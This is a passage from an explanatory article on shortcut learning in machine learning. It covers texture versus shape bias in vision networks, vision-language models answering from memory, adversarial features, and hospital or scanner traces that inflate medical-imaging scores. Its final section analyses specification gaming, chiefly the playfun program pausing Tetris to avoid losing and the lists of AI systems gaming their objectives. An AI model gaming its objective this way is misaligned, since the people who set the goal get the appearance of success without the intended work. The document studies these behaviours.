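| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

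Scores in the same column can be compared directly because every observer saw images altered in the same way. These comparisons show that ResNet-50 became much more robust with better training, though the researchers caution that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the test. Comparing scores across a row is less reliable because the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how much of each cue survived. A stronger blur reduced texture to 35%, but it also reduced shape to 66%.

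The 3 by 3 shuffle has the opposite problem, because it barely reduced people's accuracy even though people, unlike networks, are supposed to depend on global shape. Large pieces of an object are apparently enough to recognize it, so the results in this column are weak evidence about whether a network can use an outline.

Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two features at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left intact, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only color. This supports their view, although texture that remained after suppression could have helped in the shape condition too.

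### The reply

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the texture hypothesis and objects that suppression leaves residual cues. He agrees that background texture spoiled the original cue-conflict images, so he built simpler ones. Each is 28 by 28 pixels and shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Shape or texture alone is enough to classify all 5,000 training images. The networks had near-perfect accuracy when the cues agreed. When he swapped the textures, their predictions followed texture, and accuracy measured by shape collapsed. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

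The swapped images show a real preference, because the texture was confined to the object. The comparison between single cues is less convincing, because Kayyam filled the whole image with texture in the texture-only condition. He did this to avoid giving away the shape, but it gives texture the same advantage in area that he criticizes in the 2019 images.

Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from convolution and that more data will not remove it. However, his experiment does not isolate convolution, since the fully connected network and vision transformer he tested also did better with texture alone. A modified CNN with fewer active units used shape more, but the improvement disappeared on textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing. Any result with two shapes and two textures also depends on how conspicuous the designer made each shape and texture.

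Burgert and colleagues have better evidence on the role of data. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on different kinds of images. When trained on everyday photographs, it depended most on local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on color. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense because a field and a residential area differ more in pattern than in outline. An architecture that always preferred texture would not produce these differences.

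*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticizes both methods. It argues that the suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios, and it proposes a new dataset and metric.

### Local contours and whole outlines

Part of this dispute is about what counts as texture. A striped ear has both a contour and a pattern, and Kriegeskorte remarked that one can think of texture as "shape at a fine scale". CNNs use small-scale detail, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape and others might call texture. Either way, a network that uses the curve of an ear may still fail to use the outline of the whole cat.

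Before the argument over texture began, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested networks on silhouettes filled with the surface texture of a different object. Shape influenced the networks' answers somewhat for manufactured objects but little or not at all for animals. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, though they classified some plain silhouettes correctly.

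The researchers then rearranged the parts of silhouettes but kept the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed the local contour but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty recognizing the objects, but the networks failed. This is the clearest evidence that those networks used shape only locally, but it covers only CNNs from 2018 or earlier.

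A much larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training methods. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became samples of texture, such as fur, with no recognizable outline. In a third condition, many small objects filled the picture, which preserved internal detail but destroyed the usual outline.

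No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, networks consistently did worse than people. The paper does not give the size of this gap, which matters because the best networks in the suppression test came close to human scores.

The cause is also unsettled. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, describes the gap as structural rather than a matter of data, but also reports that the leading hypothesis attributes it to training on large image collections in which texture predicts the label. These explanations have different remedies. A survey of trained networks can show that a weakness is widespread, but telling the explanations apart would require varying the training and the architecture independently.

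Shading and internal contours add to the shape information in an object's outline by indicating depth. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* examines these cues in people and in three networks, ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-16 and SWIN. How much the cues help people depends on whether the view of the object is canonical (typical). The paper argues that if the cues helped networks equally with canonical and non-canonical views, this would be evidence that networks do not represent objects as volumes in the way people do.

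### Scale and captions

Larger networks classify images by shape more often. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% on the cue-conflict images, compared with the 20–30% typical of earlier networks. They trained the model on about four billion images with category labels and no captions, so a high score does not require language. The model also differed from earlier ones in architecture and data, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

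Training with captions may also help. In the suppression test, CLIP came closest to people overall. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape, compared with 63.6% for a ViT of the same size. But DeiT, which is also the same size and was trained without captions, kept 73.0%, so most of the improvement over the ViT can be achieved without them.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this with a test that avoids the forced choice. The test uses pairs of images built from the same local pieces in different arrangements, so one image might depict a wolf and the other an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both, which it cannot do from the pieces alone. The top scorers among 86 models included some trained with captions, as well as DINOv2, which learned from images without captions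 or labels.

Unlike CLIP, vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) showed these models the cue-conflict images and varied the wording of the question. This moved shape bias between 49% and 72% without any change to the images or the network's parameters, so at least part of the score reflects how the model interpreted the question.

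### Answering from memory

Language is also a new source of shortcuts. A model that has learned from text that dogs have four legs can answer "How many legs does this dog have?" without counting. That answer is right for nearly every photograph of a dog, so an i.i.d. test will not expose the shortcut.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images so that the usual answer was wrong, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. The images covered seven domains, including chess pieces, optical illusions and patterned grids. Five leading models of early 2025 answered counting questions about the unaltered subjects perfectly, but their average accuracy on the altered images was 17.05%.

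Two findings point to prior knowledge as the cause of the low scores, though poor counting could also produce them. About three quarters of the wrong answers would have been right for the familiar version. Accuracy also rose by 21.09 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, even though the thing to be counted had not changed. The background seems to help a model identify the subject and so recall the usual number.

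Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about 2 points. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined. These models are well over a year old, and later ones may do much better.

Visual errors can come from weak shape perception as well as from memory. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems had trouble deciding which of two blobs matched a third and separating overlapping shapes. A blob has no usual number of parts to recall, so those errors probably come from perception. An altered logo can trigger both problems at once, so Vo and colleagues needed the unaltered versions and the pattern of errors to distinguish them.

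### Features that people cannot see

People can see fur and grass, but they can't notice the change in an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors are connected to the task. Many researchers had treated them as a flaw in the network, unrelated to the task.

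They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if a tiny change to the image can make it indicate the wrong label, even though it predicts the right one in ordinary photographs.

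To find out whether networks learn such features, the researchers slightly altered a training image, say of a dog, until a network classified it as a cat, and then labeled it "cat". A person looking at the resulting dataset would see mostly wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for instance, were relabeled as the same other class. The visible features were then consistently matched with the wrong label, and a network that learned them would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs. The new network still scored 43.7%, which means the imperceptible changes must have contained information that is true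 of real photographs.

The result does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that fooled one network but not others. Networks trained on those images learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either predictive features or quirks of a single network.

Non-robust features are predictive. They help a network classify new photographs from the same source, so training for accuracy gives it no reason to ignore them. A network that uses grass to recognize cows can fail on an ordinary photograph of a cow on a beach, whereas a non-robust feature may fail only when someone tampers with the image. Such a feature counts as a shortcut if the designers wanted a classifier that withstands tampering or one that relies on features people can see.

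Whether texture is a core or a spurious feature also depends on the task. It may well be core for a satellite classifier that separates fields from houses, but it is spurious for a classifier meant to recognize cats regardless of their coat. Kayyam wants networks to use more shape, but says that those that rely more on texture are not "cheating", because their behavior follows from their architecture, objective and optimization.

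## Images that reveal the hospital, scanner or camera

An image also carries traces of how it was made. Scanners differ in contrast and noise, hospitals place different markers on their X-rays, and cameras and websites compress pictures differently. Like the non-robust features above, many of these traces are invisible to people. They become shortcuts when they correlate with the label, which happens easily in medicine because a disease can be more common among one hospital's patients than another's.

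Suppose pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, and X-rays from the two look slightly different. A network trained on images from both can lower its loss by recognizing the hospital and giving higher pneumonia scores to images from the one where the disease is more common. It will then perform well on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, even if it hasn't learned to detect any sign of disease in the lungs.

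### A score from the hospital alone

Medical studies often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. A model gives each image a score, and the AUC is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Take two hospitals that each supply 1,000 X-rays. At hospital A 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 5% do.

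| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Score for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| B | 50 | 950 | 0.05 |

The model in this example ignores the lungs and uses the hospital's rate as its score. There are 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The model ranks the patient with pneumonia higher in 300 × 950 = 285,000 pairs and lower in 50 × 700 = 35,000. The other 257,500 pairs are ties, because both patients come from the same hospital. On the pooled data, therefore,

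AUC = (285,000 + 257,500/2) / 577,500 ≈ 0.716

Within each hospital, every image has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The model can't help a doctor at either hospital tell which patients have pneumonia.

More generally, let a be the share of patients with the disease who come from hospital A, and b the share of patients without the disease who come from there. The AUC of the hospital-only model is (1 + a − b)/2. It is 1 if all patients with the disease come from A and all others come from B.

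### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUC of three networks on new images.

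| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. A model that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate, as in the example above, reached 0.861 on the pooled images.

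The network's 0.931 is misleading because it mostly reflects the difference between its two hospitals. Its 0.815 in Indiana is slightly higher than its score within either hospital alone, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that it failed to work elsewhere. It also did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network. The Indiana figures are imprecise, however, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

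The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the pneumonia rates. They drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899, but the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The network had apparently learned to predict pneumonia partly from which hospital an image came from. It may also have learned less about lungs, although the confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap.

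A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal marker that technicians use to show the patient's left or right side. Removing the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

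Images from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

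*RoentMod* (2026) lists markers of the hospital or department among the well-established causes of shortcut learning in medical imaging. Masking experiments in *Mask of Truth* (2025) showed that networks can rely on irrelevant parts of medical images, and the evidence was strong for chest X-rays.

### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high scores. They often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. A model that recognizes the source then has a perfect AUC. Nobody can check its AUC within a source, because each source contains only positive or only negative images.

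DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (preprint 2020, journal article 2021) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. They also assembled a second dataset from one region of Spain, although its positive and negative images still came from separate collections. They report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish data. Networks trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. In each case, the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

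Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different label definitions do not explain the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, but fell only from nearly 100% to 99% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the network used the marker, but one pair of images cannot show how much of the overall score came from markers.

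DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital may not expose every shortcut, because the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam can correlate with the diagnosis at both hospitals. They infer that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They showed that the networks lost about half their performance on new data and could detect some of the remaining shortcut cues at both sites, but they did not measure how much those cues contributed.

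Later research suggests that the presence of such cues depends largely on who assembles the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though other cues could still be present in those. Performance can also drop between datasets from the same source. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 network whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution.

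A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Beer, beans and knees

Pneumonia leaves a real sign in the image that a network could have learned. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose labels that leave no such sign. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images from a large American study of osteoarthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

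Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. ZME Science mistakenly called these figures accuracy rates, which would mean the share of patients the network classified correctly. An AUC of 0.73 means that the network ranked a random pair of patients correctly 73% of the time.

Since knees contain no record of what people eat, the network must have used something that correlates with diet. It may have used signs of the hospital, since a network of the same type can identify which clinical center supplied an X-ray in this collection with over 95% accuracy, and the centers' patients differ. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. The network may also have used the patient's anatomy. Men and women differ in how much beer they drink and in knee size, so some of the score may come from the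 knee itself and would persist at a new hospital.

The experiment is most useful as a control. If a network can reach an AUC of 0.73 for a label that cannot be seen in the image, then the same AUC for a real disease is weak evidence that the disease is visible in the image.

### The individual machine

Recent work has found traces specific to a single device. Photoacoustic imaging shows blood vessels by sending light into tissue and detecting the resulting ultrasound. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study with images from four photoacoustic devices and two groups of patients tested for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Networks identified with 100% accuracy which device had produced an image, even among devices of the same model.

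The researchers then varied how closely the device correlated with the patient's health. When the two were correlated, networks trained to detect the disease used the device as a shortcut. Each physical device therefore needs to scan both patients and healthy volunteers. Using the same model of device for both groups is not enough. The study is small and covers only one kind of imaging.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. X-ray diffraction reveals a material's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) reports that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy. The researchers started with networks trained on ImageNet, trained one of them further on simulated diffraction images, and then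 trained both on the same 250 real images.

The two networks had similar accuracy on ordinary tests, but robustness tests and maps of the image regions that influenced each network showed that they used different cues. The network trained without simulated data relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on Bragg reflections, the bright features that the crystal structure produces. The simulations probably helped because they tied the answer to the reflections rather than to a real instrument's noise. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar divergence between networks, but here the researchers could also identify the cues.

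### Cameras and compression

Hospital datasets are often small and come from a few sources, but studies of visual encoders suggest that the problem persists even with millions of pictures from the web. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which other programs use to classify or search for images.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders. They trained a linear classifier on the encoders' features to predict how each picture had been processed or taken. For encoders trained with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with over 80% accuracy, against about 17% for guessing. To predict the camera's manufacturer, the researchers hid the central 95% of each picture so that its subject could not reveal the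 answer. The classifier's accuracy still exceeded 20% for all the caption-trained encoders and 30% for some, against 11% for guessing.

Information in the features does no harm if later programs don't use it, so Ramos and colleagues also tested whether it interfered with recognition. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Encoders did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to less than 85%, apparently because it treated pictures from the same type of camera as more similar.

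Compression strongly affected classification only when the researchers deliberately matched it to the correct or incorrect class. When they assigned compression levels at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Compression traces are therefore a risk mainly when they correlate with the class labels.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) concluded that the sensitivity came from correlations of this kind in the training data. Photographers choose equipment and settings to suit the subject. In a large web collection, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

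To test the explanation, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They compressed a chosen percentage of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. When all the settings were random, the trained network's features contained almost no information about compression. As the percentage rose, the features contained more information about compression, and also about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general.

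At high percentages, the network's accuracy fell on ordinary test images. But as with the pooled hospitals, the shortcut raised accuracy on the i.i.d. test, where images were compressed in the same pattern as the training set.

In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues used natural correlations, selecting three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images in which camera settings and subject were strongly, moderately or weakly correlated. Networks trained on the strongly correlated set were the most easily misled by the camera and the worst at recognizing objects. The recognition result is harder to interpret, because the researchers strengthened the correlation by keeping only the most frequent topics for each combination of settings, and a narrower range of subjects could reduce accuracy on its own.

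Encoders trained without captions or labels, such as DINOv2, are less sensitive to these traces. Their training involves heavy blurring and color changes, which damage the traces. Adding such changes to ordinary training on ImageNet greatly reduced the sensitivity. Many programs use the same encoder, so its sensitivity matters beyond the encoder itself. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that shortcuts in a pretrained medical model can spread to every task built on it.

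### When the hospital is useful information

A doctor who works where pneumonia is common should suspect it more readily. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after an X-ray finding are the odds before it multiplied by how much more likely that finding is in patients with the disease than in those without.

Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. At hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, the shadow raises the odds from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of 81%. At hospital B, where 5% have it, the odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of 34%. A model may therefore be right to give the same image different probabilities at the two hospitals.

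The adjustment is legitimate as long as the rates are real and still apply. If hospital C buys the same scanner as hospital A but has hospital B's patients, a network that recognizes the scanner will estimate 81% when the correct figure is 34%. Part of the difference in rates may come from the labels. Zech and colleagues say their Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so a network could have learned how the hospital labeled its reports. A developer can get the same benefit without the scanner cue by entering the local rate as a separate number, which a hospital can correct when its patients change.

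Even a correct disease rate for a hospital does not help rank its patients, because it multiplies all their odds by the same factor. A model that has learned only to identify the hospital therefore cannot help doctors decide whose X-ray to read first, even if it scored well on pooled data. Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal this problem.

Some cues vary between patients at one hospital but are still of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may score well at every hospital, so testing it at a new one would not expose the shortcut. It would fail on patients who have just arrived in the emergency department, who have no tube yet and still need a diagnosis.

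For other tasks, traces of how an image was made are the core feature. Telling a photograph from the output of an image generator requires such pixel-level evidence. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks they had made more sensitive to compression detected generated images better than a network trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged 57.3% accuracy.

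## The program that paused Tetris

The failures described so far come from image classifiers. When writers extend the idea of shortcut learning to game playing, they often start with a program that paused Tetris just before it would have lost. Tom Murphy VII (2013) built the program and described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. He published the paper on April 1 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, but the work is real, and he released the source code and videos of the results.

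Murphy wanted to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console from the 1980s. The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and its controller has eight buttons. It produces about 60 frames (still pictures) per second. Murphy ran the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can save the complete state of a game to return to later. The same button presses from the same state always have the same result. A program can therefore try some presses, check the result and go back, which is the "time travel" in the paper's full title.

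The system has two parts. Learnfun uses a short recording of a person playing to infer what counts as winning. Playfun then searches for button presses that win by that standard. Neither uses the game's picture, sound or rules.

### How learnfun infers what winning is

Murphy assumed that winning always makes some number in memory go up, such as the score, the level or the player's position. Learnfun therefore looks for bytes that tend to rise during the recording. Single bytes are not enough, because some fall when the player makes progress. In Super Mario Bros., for example, World 2-1 follows World 1-4, so the second number drops from 4 to 1.

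A lexicographic ordering solves this problem. It compares two states of memory the way a dictionary compares two words. The first byte on a list decides, unless it is equal in both states, in which case the second byte decides, and so on. Formally, for a list of memory locations L₁, …, Lₖ, state A is lower than state B if there is a position p such that

A[Lᵢ] = B[Lᵢ] for every i < p, and A[Lₚ] < B[Lₚ]

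With the list (world, level), World 2-1 is higher than World 1-4 because 2 is greater than 1, and the levels don't matter.

Learnfun builds each list one byte at a time. It picks each byte at random from those that break at least one tie left by the earlier bytes and never make the ordering fall from one frame of the recording to the next. The list is finished when no byte qualifies. Learnfun makes 50 orderings from the whole recording and 3 from each tenth of it. It makes others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart, which helps it ignore brief reversals, such as Mario stepping back to get around an obstacle.

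Learnfun also gives each ordering a weight. It ranks the distinct values the ordering took during the recording and converts each rank to a fraction from 0 to just under 1. The weight is the fraction at the end of the recording minus the fraction at the beginning, or zero if that is negative. An ordering with N distinct values that starts at its lowest and ends at its highest gets a weight of 1 − 1/N, which is 0.95 for a score that took 20 values and 0.99975 for a counter that the game increased on each of 4,000 frames.

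Murphy describes the ideal ordering as one that starts at its minimum, ends at its maximum and climbs steadily. A frame counter fits this description perfectly, even though it rises whether or not the player does anything useful.

### One ordering during play, pause and game over

Suppose an ordering lists the high byte of the score, then the low byte, then a frame counter, and their current values are 2, 40 and 100. Suppose also that the counter keeps running while the game is paused and that losing resets the score. The table shows three possible states one second, or 60 frames, later.

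| Next second | Score high | Score low | Frame counter | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play: place a piece for 12 points | 2 | 52 | 160 | Higher, by the second byte |
| Pause | 2 | 40 | 160 | Higher, by the third byte |
| Game over | 0 | 0 | 160 | Lower, by the first byte |

This ordering puts playing above pausing and pausing above losing. A program that always chose the highest-ranked outcome would play as long as it could place another piece, and would pause once every other choice led to game over.

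The order of the bytes matters. If the frame counter came first, all three outcomes would count as higher, including game over. Learnfun would add no bytes after such a counter, because a number that changes on every frame leaves no ties to break. An ordering of the two score bytes alone would treat the pause as a tie with the present. (A real counter needs more than one byte, since a single byte returns to 0 after about four seconds.)

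### How playfun searches

Murphy first tried all 256 button combinations on each frame and kept the best one. Mario at best twitched in place, because a single frame of input rarely affects progress on the next frame. Learnfun therefore also cuts the recorded button presses into chunks of 10 frames, or a sixth of a second, which Murphy calls motifs. The more often a chunk occurs in the recording, the more often playfun tries it.

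Playfun keeps 40 candidate futures. Each is a sequence of button presses built from motifs, with a target length of between 50 and 800 frames (about 0.8 to 13 seconds). It then repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move. If some of these are identical, it adds random motifs to bring the number back to 40.
2. It tries each candidate from the current state and follows it with each of the futures, which makes about 1,600 combinations.
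3. It uses the weighted orderings to compare the memory at the end of each combination with the memory at the start. A candidate's score depends only on the futures in which the orderings go up overall.
4. It commits to the candidate with the highest score.
5. It drops the 5 futures that did worst, replaces 7 other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extends the rest to their target lengths.

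The futures have to be long because a loss may not show up in memory at once. When Mario dies, for example, memory changes little until the game sends him back to an earlier point. Playfun can avoid the death only if some of its futures extend past that reset. It also occasionally returns to a stretch it has already played and tries to improve it. All this is so slow that an hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

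Murphy tuned the system on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on other games with the same settings. It finished Mario's first level every time, and in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, it cleared more levels than his own recording. It did poorly in a karate game because the orderings can only track numbers that go up, and the main aim of that game is to lower the opponent's health. In the summary of a talk, *Learnfun and Playfun*, Murphy says the approach works on dozens of games without modification, though he calls some of the results "hilariously bad".

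### What happened in Tetris

Tetris was one of the games that playfun played badly. It spent several seconds moving in and out of the menu before it started a game. Murphy describes its placement of the pieces as "worse than random", and it never cleared a line. He suggests that placing a piece earns a few points, which probably counted as progress, so playfun stacked pieces quickly instead of fitting them together. It played slightly better near the top of the screen, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. It paused just before the piece that would have ended the game, and it never resumed.

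Playfun could pause only because Murphy's recording began in the menus. On this console, the Start button both selects menu items and pauses a game in progress. Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus, so it was among the motifs. If he had started recording after the menus and never paused, playfun would probably have been unable to pause. It could not have avoided losing by pressing nothing, because the pieces fall by themselves.

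Murphy calls the pause the only clever thing the program does in Tetris and quotes the film *WarGames*: "the only winning move is not to play."

### Why it may have paused

Murphy reports that playfun paused Tetris because a loss was imminent, but he doesn't report the scores behind the decision. He explains the pausing more fully for Bubble Bobble, where playfun also paused when the situation looked bad. It once paused for about 1,000 frames (17 seconds), then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

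He suggests two reasons. Some bytes keep rising during a pause, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, so a paused game probably looks like modest progress. Pausing also gives playfun time to discard bad futures and generate new ones until a good one comes along.

Both reasons could apply to Tetris. Murphy's graph of the Tetris orderings seems to include frame counters, which rise smoothly throughout the recording. The scoring rule also suggests that something was rising during the pause. A future adds nothing to a candidate's score if the orderings fall or stay the same, so a completely frozen game should score no better than a loss. The second reason could explain why only the Bubble Bobble pause ended. That game had a way out, which a new future eventually included, but Tetris may have had none because the pieces were stacked to the top.

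Something similar happened while Murphy was developing playfun. The weight of the motif "press no buttons" sometimes grew until every future consisted of waiting. He blamed frame counters and the music byte, and he limited the weights. This makes it more plausible that counters also favored the pause in Tetris, but it doesn't prove it. Removing the counters from the orderings and running the game again would test this directly, but Murphy reports no such test.

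The two reasons need different remedies. Murphy was reluctant to ban the Start button and proposed letting playfun skip a turn so that it could look for better futures without pausing. That would give it more time to search, but a pause would still look like progress if a counter kept rising.

### How it became a reinforcement learning story

Playfun chooses each move by simulating the consequences in the emulator and scoring them with orderings that learnfun fixed beforehand. It is not a neural network, and Murphy did not train it by reinforcement learning, so it has no policy that improves over many games.

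The system comes closest to trial-and-error learning when playfun adjusts the weights of its motifs. Playfun raises or lowers the weight of the motif it has just used, depending on whether the game seems to be going well or badly. The weight affects only how often playfun proposes a motif, and Murphy thinks the adjustment is probably unnecessary. Learnfun infers its orderings from data, so the whole system can reasonably be called a simple kind of machine learning.

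Later accounts left out most of this. *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, an early list on the forum LessWrong, describes the case in one sentence, as an algorithm that pauses Tetris so that it never loses. The sentence does not mention reinforcement learning, but the next example on the list is a reinforcement learning agent that rides a simulated bicycle in circles.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, then collected such cases in a longer list, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her list covers systems such as reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the best. One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, correctly names playfun and cites Murphy's paper.

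Another copy is confusingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, although it is about systems that game their objectives. It labels most entries by method, many of them "Reinforcement learning" and the Tetris entry "PlayFun". It also inaccurately gives the program's goal as maximizing the score. Playfun maximized orderings of memory bytes, and the score was at most one component of them.

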